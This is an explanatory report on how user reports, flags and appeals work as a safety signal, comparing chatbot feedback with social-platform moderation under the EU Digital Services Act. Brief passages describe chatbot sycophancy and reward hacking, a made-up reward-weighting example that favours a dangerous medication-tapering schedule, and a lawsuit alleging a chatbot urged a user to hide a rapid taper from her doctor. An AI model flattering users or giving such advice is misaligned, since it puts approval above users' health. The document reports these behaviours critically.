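# User reports and feedback as a safety signal for deployed AI systems

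## What a user report is and what it can reveal

A user report, or flag, is a message from a user telling the company behind an online service that a particular piece of content or AI answer is harmful or breaks a rule. Social networks and video sites have received large numbers of reports for years, and their record is the best available evidence of how reporting works at scale. Chatbot makers collect reports too. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found some way to send feedback in 32 of them. The usual form is a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, often with a list of complaints to tick and a box for comments. Deliberate judgements like these are explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from behaviour, for example when a user rephrases a question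 or gives up and leaves.

Suppose a man with epilepsy asks a chatbot how to come off his seizure medicine. The chatbot gives him a schedule for going from a full dose to nothing in six days. His sister, a nurse, sees the reply and tells him that stopping so fast can cause severe seizures. He presses thumbs-down and writes "this is dangerous" in the feedback box.

The example is invented, but a lawsuit concerns similar advice. *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026. They allege that the chatbot coached their daughter to taper off her seizure medicine rapidly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor. The man in the example sent a report because somebody told him the answer was wrong, but a user who trusts such an answer has no reason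 to report it.

After he presses the button, up to seven things can happen:

1. Receipt: the company stores his message, ideally together with the conversation.
2. Triage: staff or software sort incoming reports by urgency and type, and decide who looks at which ones first.
3. Review: a person or an automated system examines the answer and decides whether the complaint is right.
4. Grouping: an analyst puts the report beside others that describe the same behaviour.
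5. Diagnosis: engineers look for the cause, which may lie in the model, in its instructions or in the software around it.
6. Correction: the company changes something and checks that the change worked.
7. Reply: the company tells the man, or the public, what it found and did.

A report can stall anywhere along this path. Triage, for instance, may need facts that the form didn't ask for. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that developers say they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and the user's location to fix a problem. Yet most of the reporting systems they surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. For review, OpenAI combines automated systems with a team of trained experts, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

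In 2026, one set of user complaints led to fixes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how users began to complain in early March that the company's programming tool had got worse. Staff could not at first tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and neither their own use of the tool nor their tests reproduced the problem. The complaints had three causes. On 4 March, engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, they shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour. On 16 April, they added an instruction to be brief, which hurt the quality of the code. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints together looked like a vague general decline. The company undid the last of the three on 20 April, published its explanation and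 thanked the users who had sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. The account is the company's own and concerns quality rather than safety, but a safety report has to go through the same steps.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is a real event that caused harm or broke such a policy. The chatbot's tendency to write six-day schedules is a flaw, and it would have led to an incident if the man had ended up in hospital after following his schedule.

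### Why developers need the signal

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that users often send orders of magnitude more queries than any test set contains, so a pre-release test can miss failures even when its questions resemble real ones. For example, a failure that occurs once in a million answers has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 10,000 questions, but at 100 million conversations a day it happens about 100 times a day.

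Test questions often do not resemble real ones, either. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues note that developers mostly test in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to narrow this gap. The researchers take recent conversations without identifying details, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write its own. The prompts then match recent real use, but they don't include questions that nobody put to the old model, and somebody still has to recognise a bad reply.

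Software that monitors live conversations has a different weakness, which is that it may miss problems its designers did not foresee. OpenAI runs automated tools over ChatGPT to detect content that may be harmful or may violate its usage policies, but a tapering schedule in calm medical prose may look like nothing those tools were designed to catch. Experts at the workshops behind the NIST report described a general tendency to search where data is easy to get, which they called the streetlight effect. Some tools do help analysts notice unexpected patterns, including Anthropic's Clio, which groups large batches of chats. But Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that a collection of all chats yields different insights from a collection that users picked out because something had gone wrong. They credit individual reports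 with finding "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to look for. The man's chat log ends with a schedule and does not include his sister's warning, which the developer learns of only if he reports it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether AI models can notice the problems that users report. They extracted complaints from real conversations and had a model revise each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger of their two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases where the model had fixed the problem only with the complaint, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of the larger model's cases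 and 54% of the smaller one's.

Those last figures are less reliable than they look, because a model also decided what counted as fixed, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Agreement was high in a parallel experiment that used errors the team had planted. In that experiment, the judge chose the corrected answer in 81% of the smaller model's cases but only 55% of the larger one's. So the blind spot is real, but its size depends a good deal on the setting.

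A report can also let engineers see a conversation that privacy rules would otherwise keep from them. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted, Anthropic said that its evaluations had missed a decline users were describing, and that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback.

### One message, three uses

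The man's message can be a request to fix this one answer and perhaps to tell him what a safe schedule looks like. It can also be evidence of a wider fault, if an analyst wants to know how many other people have received such schedules. And it can be training data, one thumbs-down among millions that make the next version of the model less likely to give answers like this one.

Each use of user reports has different requirements. Someone handling a single case needs to be able to contact the person involved quickly, and a fortieth copy of the same complaint only adds work. For an analyst, that repetition is the finding, and each copy needs a date and a model version. A training team wants many judgements in a uniform format, from people who resemble the overall user base.

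Dai and colleagues compare two American reporting systems outside AI, each designed for a different purpose. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles complaints individually, passing each one to the bank concerned and requiring the bank to respond. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaint database as a whole, although academics who analysed the complaints together did find troubling trends. The administrators of VAERS, the national system for reports of adverse events after vaccination, look for side effects that occur unusually often after a particular vaccine rather than focusing on any single report. A chatbot developer that replies to every complaint could similarly overlook a fault common to all of them.

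Reusing feedback most easily goes wrong in training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback follows an answer that really was unsatisfying, yet training on that feedback improved a model's results on one benchmark and not on a harder one. One reason is that many complaints concern one person's wishes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan, a reasonable request that shouldn't shape every later pasta recipe. The model they used to screen the complaints classified only 47.9% of them as holding a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question.

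### How a chatbot learns from human judgements

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model on a very large body of text, then tune it on examples of good answers. Human judgements have most of their influence in the next stage, when people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or rate a single answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common next step is to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices. The preference model can score any new answer, including answers that no human has seen. That score is the reward signal, the number that training pushes the chatbot to increase.

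OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely and answers like the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects the result. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users can supply one of these signals, as they did in an April 2025 ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

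A made-up example shows why the weights matter. The chatbot can either tell the man to call his doctor before changing anything or give him the six-day schedule he asked for. The advice to call the doctor scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while the schedule scores 0.3 and 0.8. If approval gets 20% of the weight and accuracy gets the rest, the advice scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.40. If approval gets 70%, the schedule scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55, and training makes such schedules more common.

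Reward hacking means raising the reward signal in ways that do not serve the purpose it was meant to measure. The best-known form in chatbots is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop working once somebody uses it as a target. The law also came up at the NIST workshops.

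### Four quantities

Whatever the use, four numbers determine what a pile of reports is worth. They are how often the harm occurs, the reporting rate (the share of people who meet the problem and then report it), the share of reports that are true, and the delay before action. The first three are tied together. If each person reports a problem at most once, then

harmful answers × reporting rate = reports × share of reports that are true

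The developer sees only one of these terms directly, the number of reports. Say that a chatbot gives a million answers about medicines in a month and 100 people report one as dangerous. Very different months fit that count:

| Harmful answers | Reporting rate | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 20 | 80% |

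The harm in the bottom row is eighty times as common as in the top one, but the number of reports is the same. A rise in that number is no easier to interpret. Reports may double because the model got worse, or because a designer moved the report button from a menu to the space under the answer, where Frik and colleagues found that every participant in their tests noticed it. They may also double because of brigading, which is organised reporting or rating by a group that wants to force an outcome regardless of the merits.

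A developer needs information beyond the reports themselves to separate the terms. Reviewers can check a random sample of reports to estimate the share that are true. They can also estimate how often harm occurs, whether or not anyone complains, from a random sample of conversations. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues applied an automated classifier to such a sample, 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. The developer can then divide the estimated number of true reports by the estimated number of harmful answers to get the reporting rate. For example, 80 true reports out of 8,000 harmful answers is a rate of 1%.

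That 1% is an average, and it can hide harms that hardly anyone reports. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline. People who like what a chatbot tells them do not complain about it, even when it is bad for them. Sampling also has gaps, because a classifier has access only to the transcript, which doesn't show what the user did next.

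Delay adds to the harm, because a flaw can keep affecting users while a company works out what their reports mean. The Claude Code bug of 26 March stayed in place for 15 days. A flaw that produced 8,000 dangerous answers a month would produce about 4,000 in that time.

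## How platforms receive, sort and answer user flags

Someone who reports a post on a social platform claims that it breaks either the platform's rules or the law, and platforms count the two kinds of claim separately. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms on reports, appeals and transparency, treats a claim of illegality as a notice and gives the sender certain rights.

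Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let any person or organisation report specific content they consider illegal, as Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci explain in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). The platform must confirm receipt, decide promptly and not arbitrarily, tell the sender what it decided and how to contest it, and disclose whether it used automation in the decision. Article 22 requires platforms to prioritise notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations with expertise in illegal content that a national regulator has approved. The Article 16 rights don't apply to a report that a post breaks only the platform's own rules.

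Users of X filed 224,129,805 reports of rule-breaking in the first half of 2024, about 1.2 million a day, according to Digiday's *X brings back its transparency report for the first time since 2021*. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, lists 120 notices of illegal content for the second half of 2025, fewer than five a week. Tumblr is a much smaller network, and the two figures count different things, so the gap between them does not measure a difference in harm.

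### The menu

*Rights without reach* describes a test of five large platforms by HateAid, a German organisation that counsels victims of online abuse. Its staff needed five clicks to report an illegal threat on Facebook as a breach of the platform's rules, and at least 15 to report it as a breach of the law. On all five platforms, the option to report something as illegal often came at the end of a long list, below categories such as "bullying or harassment" that sound like legal terms but lead only to the rules channel. Users who pick one of those categories unknowingly give up their Article 16 rights.

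When users reported a post as illegal, X asked which territory's laws it violated, and YouTube made them confirm several times that they meant to make a legal complaint. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube demanded the reporter's full name, which in HateAid's reading Article 16 does not require. HateAid also cites a user survey by the German organisation das NETTZ, in which people abandoned 27% of the reports they began in the illegal-content channel, often because the choices overwhelmed them. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had failed to give users simple ways to report illegal content, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

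Even a completed report carries little information. Crawford and Gillespie argued in *What Is a Flag For?* (2016) that a platform learns from a flag that somebody objected, but hardly anything about why. A click on "harassment" can come from the victim, a stranger who found the post distasteful or someone who dislikes its author. The tick-box list under a chatbot's answer has the same limit. If the man with epilepsy had ticked "inaccurate" and left the comment box empty, his complaint would have looked the same as one about a film's release date.

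In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), Zhang, Montague and Jhaver interviewed 25 social media users, most of them from marginalised groups, who had flagged posts. The users had only a patchy idea of what platforms do with flags, and they worried about their privacy and the effort involved. They still felt strongly that platforms must offer flagging, and their motives for using it included protecting other users.

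Shim and Jhaver then compared designs for reporting forms in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024). They had nearly 3,000 Americans flag posts through one of 54 versions of a form. Participants found the process more transparent when the form included the community guidelines, and felt they had more of a say when it had a box for comments. The experiment measured how fair the form seemed to them, but didn't test whether reviewers make better decisions with the extra text. A comment box helps with the problem that Crawford and Gillespie identified, but each added field is another point at which people can give up.

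### Evidence and duplicates

Platforms ask for different information to help a reviewer find a reported post and understand its context. e-Enfance is a French child-protection association that runs a national helpline and sends notices to platforms as a trusted flagger. Its *Transparency Report 2025* lists what they require: some ask for the author's username or account number, others for screenshots or links, and some for a combination. Requirements can vary even within one service. The association's staff spend an average of 60 to 75 minutes on each report, far longer than most people would spend on a post they scrolled past.

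Requests for more evidence after a report also cause delays. YouTube often emailed HateAid for further details, and in many cases the original report already contained them. After one such request in 2025, HateAid waited 23 days.

Platforms also have to handle repeat reports of the same item. TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech about 30,128 separate items in the second half of 2025, or nearly two per item, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains that the company's reviewers decide notices by hand and apply the original decision to any duplicate, so that two people don't get conflicting answers about the same post. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that a mistaken first decision can be applied to a later notice with better evidence.

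Chatbot developers find it harder to spot duplicate reports than social media platforms do. Everyone who reports a viral post has seen the same post, but two people who get the same dangerous advice from a chatbot will usually get it in different words. The developer has to group reports by meaning, and will sometimes treat two faults as one or split one fault in two.

### Ordering the queue

Meta's software ranks items for review by how severe they are, how quickly they are spreading and how likely they are to break the company's rules. Posts about terrorism or suicide get priority because they could lead to harm offline. The queue mixes user reports with posts flagged by Meta's own detection tools, so a reported post may be reviewed after one that no user has reported.

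One simple way to combine the three factors, though not necessarily Meta's, is to multiply them. For example, a post encouraging suicide with a severity of 10, 500 more expected viewers and a 60% chance of breaking the rules would score 3,000. An investment scam with a severity of 4, 50,000 expected viewers and a 30% chance of breaking the rules would score 60,000. An insult aimed at a private individual, with a severity of 3, 40 expected viewers and a 90% chance, would score 108.

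The scam ranks first by a wide margin, although most people would want someone to look at the suicide post first. To put the suicide post first, the platform has to rate encouraging suicide as more than 50 times as severe as a scam, or give the most serious categories a separate queue. The insult ranks last, even though it is the most likely of the three to be a violation and may do real damage to the person it names.

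Virality is a poor guide for sorting flags about a chatbot, because a private answer usually has one reader. The developer would instead need to estimate how many other people are getting similar answers.

X trains the abuse-detection model behind its likelihood score on violations it has already caught, so the model will tend to give low scores to kinds of harm that nobody has caught before. HateAid found that platforms often failed to act on illegal posts in "algospeak", code words and symbols that people understand but automated filters miss. User reports are best at finding unfamiliar problems, but a queue that ranks reports by their resemblance to old violations can place those reports too low. Sending reviewers a random sample of low-ranked reports would be an inexpensive safeguard.

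### How a backlog builds up

Suppose a platform's reviewers can handle 100,000 reports a day and normally receive 95,000. Then a major news event brings in 120,000 a day for five days. The backlog grows by 20,000 a day and reaches 100,000. Once intake returns to normal, the reviewers can clear only 5,000 of those reports a day, so they need 20 days to catch up.

A small increase in review capacity can clear a backlog much sooner. If the team could review 105,000 reports a day, the same surge would leave 75,000 waiting. The team could then clear 10,000 of them a day and finish in seven and a half days rather than 20.

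How long each person waits depends on the order in which reviewers take reports. If reviewers take them in order of arrival, nobody waits much longer than a day, because 100,000 reports are one day's work. If they set aside the lowest-ranked reports during the surge and keep putting new arrivals ahead of them, some people wait more than three weeks.

The delay would barely change the median response time, because the 100,000 reports that reviewers set aside are only 4% of the about 2.5 million that arrive over the 25 days from the start of the surge to the end of the backlog. A platform that wants to know how long its slowest cases take also needs to track the longest waits, separately for each type of harm.

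### The decision

Reviewers at Meta and X first check a post against the company's own rules. If it breaks them, they can remove it everywhere. If not, they consider whether it is illegal, and may block it only in the country whose law it breaks. At X, a moderator who is unsure about the law can get a second or third opinion or pass the case to policy or legal specialists, who can take it to the company's lawyers if they are also unsure.

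Facebook checks notices against its own rules before considering the law, so it seldom cites the law when it acts. It acted on 126,561 user notices in the first half of 2025, and in 96% of those cases it removed the content for breaking its own policies. Posts that passed the rules check still got a legal review, but that review led to a block in only 5,175 cases. At X, by contrast, most actions on notices over one six-month period were blocks in a single country under local law. Across platforms, however, 99% of moderation decisions of all kinds in that period enforced the companies' own terms, according to the European Commission.

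A change in a platform's rules can affect how it responds to notices even when the law stays the same. HateAid reports that Facebook and Instagram left up illegal posts in 2025 that were comparable to posts they had removed in 2024, and notes that Meta had relaxed its policies on some political and religious content in January 2025. The timing is consistent with the policy change having caused the difference, but a handful of paired examples cannot establish that.

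It is not always clear whether a person made the decision. Meta states that people review all Article 16 notices on Facebook, and HateAid's timings are consistent with that, since Facebook decided only 14% of HateAid's reports in under an hour. X decided 70% within an hour and 99% within a day. HateAid suspects that X and TikTok rely heavily on automation without the labels the DSA requires. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, X marked nearly all its decisions as free of automation even though it had made them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

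Human review also has limits, including language. X reported that English was the primary language of 1,117 of its 1,275 moderators, and Italian the primary language of one. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. That figure covers all removals, most of which were not prompted by user reports.

### The reply

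Platforms often fail to tell reporters what they decided. YouTube acknowledged every report that HateAid sent, but never sent a decision on 48% of them in 2024 and about a third in 2025. TikTok gave no decision in 21% of cases. Its acknowledgements were only in-app notifications with no reference number, so someone who had filed several reports could not tell which one an acknowledgement was for.

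Auditors found the same weakness. The consultancy KPMG compared the audit reports that the DSA requires for 2024/2025 and found that auditors gave negative opinions most often on the duty to send reporters a timely decision with information on how to contest it, doing so in 43% of the reports.

Some replies are too vague to be useful. Snapchat, Roblox and Yubo sometimes told e-Enfance that they had taken appropriate measures without saying what those were, which left helpline staff with nothing to tell the victim. A missing or vague reply makes an appeal harder, because the reporter may not know there is a decision to challenge. It may also discourage people from reporting again, although none of these tests measured that.

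### Volumes, action rates and response times

Since July 2025, large platforms have had to publish their figures in a common format, and the first reports in that format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Trujillo and colleagues checked the reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025 against the EU database, to which platforms must also submit their individual decisions. The two sources should agree on how many actions followed from notices, but they often differ widely:

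| Platform | Actions after Article 16 notices, platform's own report | Same, EU database | Actions after trusted-flagger notices, platform's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 | 476 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 | none listed |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 335 | 362 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 407 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 | 120 |
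| X | 388,095 | none listed | 922 |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 | 84 |

Snapchat's two figures differ by a factor of almost 600. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that companies prepare their reports and database entries through partly separate processes and interpret the same duty differently in each. A ranking of platforms by these numbers would reflect differences in record-keeping more than differences in moderation.

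Calculating the share of notices that succeed requires both the number received and the number acted on. Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 includes both. Users sent 653,888 notices, and the company acted on about 19% of them. The share was 35% for intellectual property notices and 16% for defamation notices. These are shares of notices, which correspond only loosely to posts because one notice can name several items and several notices can name the same one. TikTok acted on about 29% of 144,000 reports of illegal content in the first half of 2024, according to Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation* (2024).

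It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 81% of Facebook's notices were wrong. Some will have been, and a later section deals with false reports. But HateAid's test provides a rough check on how often platforms reject notices that are right. Between April 2024 and July 2025, the organisation reported 301 items, including insults, incitement to hatred and banned symbols, after qualified lawyers had judged each one very likely to be illegal. Platforms removed 44% of them after a first report in 2024 and 47% in 2025:

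| Platform | Removed after a first report, 2024 | Removed after a first report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 41% |
| Instagram | 29% | 40% |
| TikTok | 26% | 46% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% |
| X | about 67% | about 67% |

HateAid warns that its results are not representative. If it spread its reports evenly, each platform received only about 30 a year, so chance could move any of these percentages by as much as 18 points either way. The overall result is more reliable. Platforms left up about half of a set of posts that lawyers had checked in advance, so a platform's decision not to act is weak evidence that the reporter was mistaken. The same caution applies to chatbot developers who want to use past review decisions to judge which users' complaints deserve attention.

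The published response times are short. Facebook's median for user notices in the first half of 2025 was 9.2 hours, and TikTok's median for illegal hate speech in the second half of the year was 3.05 hours. These medians cover different periods and material, and companies define them differently. Meta measures the time to its first action, so if a notice names two posts and the company deals with one within 24 hours and the other after seven days, it records 24 hours. Automattic's median for Tumblr measures the time to respond to a notice or act on it.

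Some reports can wait a very long time even when the median response is fast. Facebook decided 80% of HateAid's reports within a day, but two in 2025 took more than two months. Response times also exclude the time a post was up before somebody complained. Trujillo and colleagues found that the median time between the creation of a Pinterest post and a moderation decision about it was 372 days. Most of those decisions did not begin with a notice, but the figure gives an idea of how long a post can stay up before anyone at the company looks at it.

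### Trusted flaggers

Trusted flaggers send few notices, but theirs lead to removals more often than those from ordinary users. Facebook received 401 notices from trusted flaggers in the first half of 2025 and removed content in response to 79% of them, compared with 19% for ordinary users. Meta excluded another 339 trusted-flagger notices from these figures because a technical fault meant it could not tell whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram. None of those led to any action, so if all of them had concerned Facebook, the trusted-flagger share would fall to 43%.

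Trusted flaggers have legal priority, but Facebook's median time for their notices was 8.4 hours, only 48 minutes shorter than for everyone else's. These medians cannot show how much time priority saves on a given notice, because the two groups report different types of case and complex ones take longer.

On other platforms, a trusted flagger may have no way to show that it is one. The association e-Enfance, which became France's first trusted flagger in November 2024, sorted the platforms it dealt with in 2025 into six levels:

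| Level | How a trusted flagger submits a notice | Examples | Priority and tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dedicated portal | Meta, TikTok, Discord, eBay | Platform identifies the flagger; notices can be tracked |
| 2 | Dedicated email address or form | Snapchat, Google, Telegram, WhatsApp | Priority in principle; no tracking |
| 3 | The platform's general contact point under the DSA | Shein | No guarantee of priority; no tracking |
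| 4 | General form or address that mentions trusted flaggers | X, Pinterest, Roblox, Reddit | Priority in principle; no tracking |
| 5 | General form or address that does not mention them | Temu, Twitch, Yubo, CapCut | No guarantee of priority |
| 6 | No working way to report | Doxbin, KikFriender, Leakimedia | None |

The grades cover how platforms receive notices, and a high grade did not guarantee a high removal rate. TikTok, at level 1, removed content after 83% of the association's 1,021 notices. Facebook and Discord, also at level 1, had removal rates of 30% and 45.5%. Telegram, which has no tracking, removed content after 29 of 36 notices, a higher rate than Facebook's or Discord's. A portal lets flaggers follow a case and chase a late answer, but a reviewer still has to agree that the content should be removed.

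How often reviewers agree with a flag seems to depend a great deal on the material. Point de Contact, another French trusted flagger, sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and platforms removed 97% of the content, including 99.88% of the child protection content, according to Better Internet for Kids. Many of e-Enfance's cases involve harassment or humiliation, where a reviewer needs to know who the people are and what has happened between them. The same platform can also respond to two organisations' reports at very different rates. X removed about two thirds of the posts that HateAid's lawyers reported, the highest rate in that test, but acted on only 15 of e-Enfance's 65 notices, the lowest rate among the large social networks in the French report.

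## How appeals expose wrong decisions

A platform can remove a post that its rules allow or leave up one that they forbid. Authors usually notice when their posts disappear. When a platform wrongly leaves a post up, the person who reported it may be the only outsider who knows that anyone reviewed it. An appeal lets either of them ask for a second review. If only authors could appeal, appeals would reveal only wrongful removals. A company that learned from those appeals would keep relaxing its moderation without finding out how much harmful content it was leaving up.

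Article 20 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, gives a right to appeal to people whose posts or accounts a platform has restricted and to people whose notices it has turned down. They have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, according to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Software alone may not decide the complaint, but the people who decide it answer to the company that made the original decision.

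Tumblr receives far more appeals from authors than from reporters. In the second half of 2025, Automattic decided 7,423 appeals from users it had sanctioned, excluding duplicates, and approved 47% of them. Reporters sent 153 appeals, but 144 did not contest an earlier decision, and some of those were new reports. Automattic approved one of the remaining nine. Nine appeals are too few to estimate how often the company wrongly dismisses a report.

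Some platforms don't let users appeal some decisions about content they reported. HateAid found that YouTube accepted complaints about its decisions on reported videos but not on reported comments. X did not let users appeal when it rejected a report that a post broke the platform's own rules. HateAid considers both practices unlawful.

The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals do not let users add explanations or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. Without new information, a second reviewer can catch a careless mistake but will probably repeat one the first reviewer made for lack of context.

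### Internal complaints by platform

Users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems by February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

The rate differs greatly between services. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, which include these figures:

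| Service | Internal complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |

Services that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Google Search received the most complaints of any service but did not disclose their outcomes. The overall reversal rate would be 28% if it rejected all of those complaints and 56% if it accepted them all.

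The share of appeals that succeed is an unreliable measure of a platform's accuracy. SHEIN has the highest rate in the table, but a shop might win an appeal by sending a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original decision was reasonable. YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that its reviewers seldom overrule their colleagues, or that it receives many hopeless complaints. YouTube evidently believes that many are hopeless, since it issued about 1.5 million suspensions in those six months for "manifestly unfounded" complaints.

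### Taking a dispute to an outside body

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* explains that a certified body must have relevant expertise and be independent of both platforms and users. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, and users pay little or nothing, according to the Czech regulator CTU's guide, *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Platforms must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind them. Users can go to court at any stage.

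Very few people take a complaint to an out-of-court dispute body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. That percentage probably includes many cases in which the body never saw the post or account in question.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* separates these cases from the rest. The Appeals Centre is a certified body that checks whether platforms have followed their own rules. It does not decide whether content is illegal. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. If a platform does not send the relevant content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. Its decisions in that year came out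 as follows:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 |

The Appeals Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Including default decisions would raise that share to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform failed to send the content.

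Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. Across all platforms, the Appeals Centre could review fewer than 150 suspensions. It overturned 35% of them, compared with 52% for removed posts and 63% for posts left up. Users therefore had the lowest success rate on the merits in the type of dispute they most often won by default, although the few suspensions reviewed may not be typical.

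Missing evidence also affects User Rights, a certified body in Berlin. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights.

### Reported hate speech that platforms left up

The Appeals Centre's largest set of reviewed cases consists of 1,433 posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. It overturned 70% of these decisions:

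| Platform | Overturned | Upheld | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 242 | 49 | 83% |
| Instagram | 418 | 147 | 74% |
| Facebook | 235 | 150 | 61% |
| YouTube | 111 | 81 | 58% |

Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the Appeals Centre reviewed about posts left up. They chose cases they considered strong and aimed partly to document what platforms miss. These are not typical reports, so the table cannot show that TikTok wrongly rejects 83% of all hate speech reports.

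The disputes can still help a platform choose which decisions to check. The Slovak association digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of which concerned posts in Slovak. A platform could check a random sample of its decisions on Slovak posts to see whether it has a wider problem with the language.

Comparing appeals against removals with appeals against decisions to leave posts up can show whether a platform tends to be too strict or too lenient. The Appeals Centre overturned 65 of 100 decisions to remove posts under rules on restricted goods, but none of 19 decisions to leave such posts up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. This suggests that platforms are too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech, at least among the cases that people dispute. A platform that saw only the appeals against removals would conclude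 that it was too strict about both.

### What happens after a ruling

Platforms often ignore these rulings. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three organisations, and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. One group of cases concerned racist Instagram comments about a March 2026 match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, many comparing Black players to monkeys. The Appeals Centre had reviewed 20 of the comments by the time of its report and found that all of them broke Meta's rules, but several stayed online.

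Compliance with appeal decisions varies by company. User Rights found that TikTok's handling of the content ended up in line with User Rights' decision in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Posts can also stay up while a case is pending, and the Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to decide.

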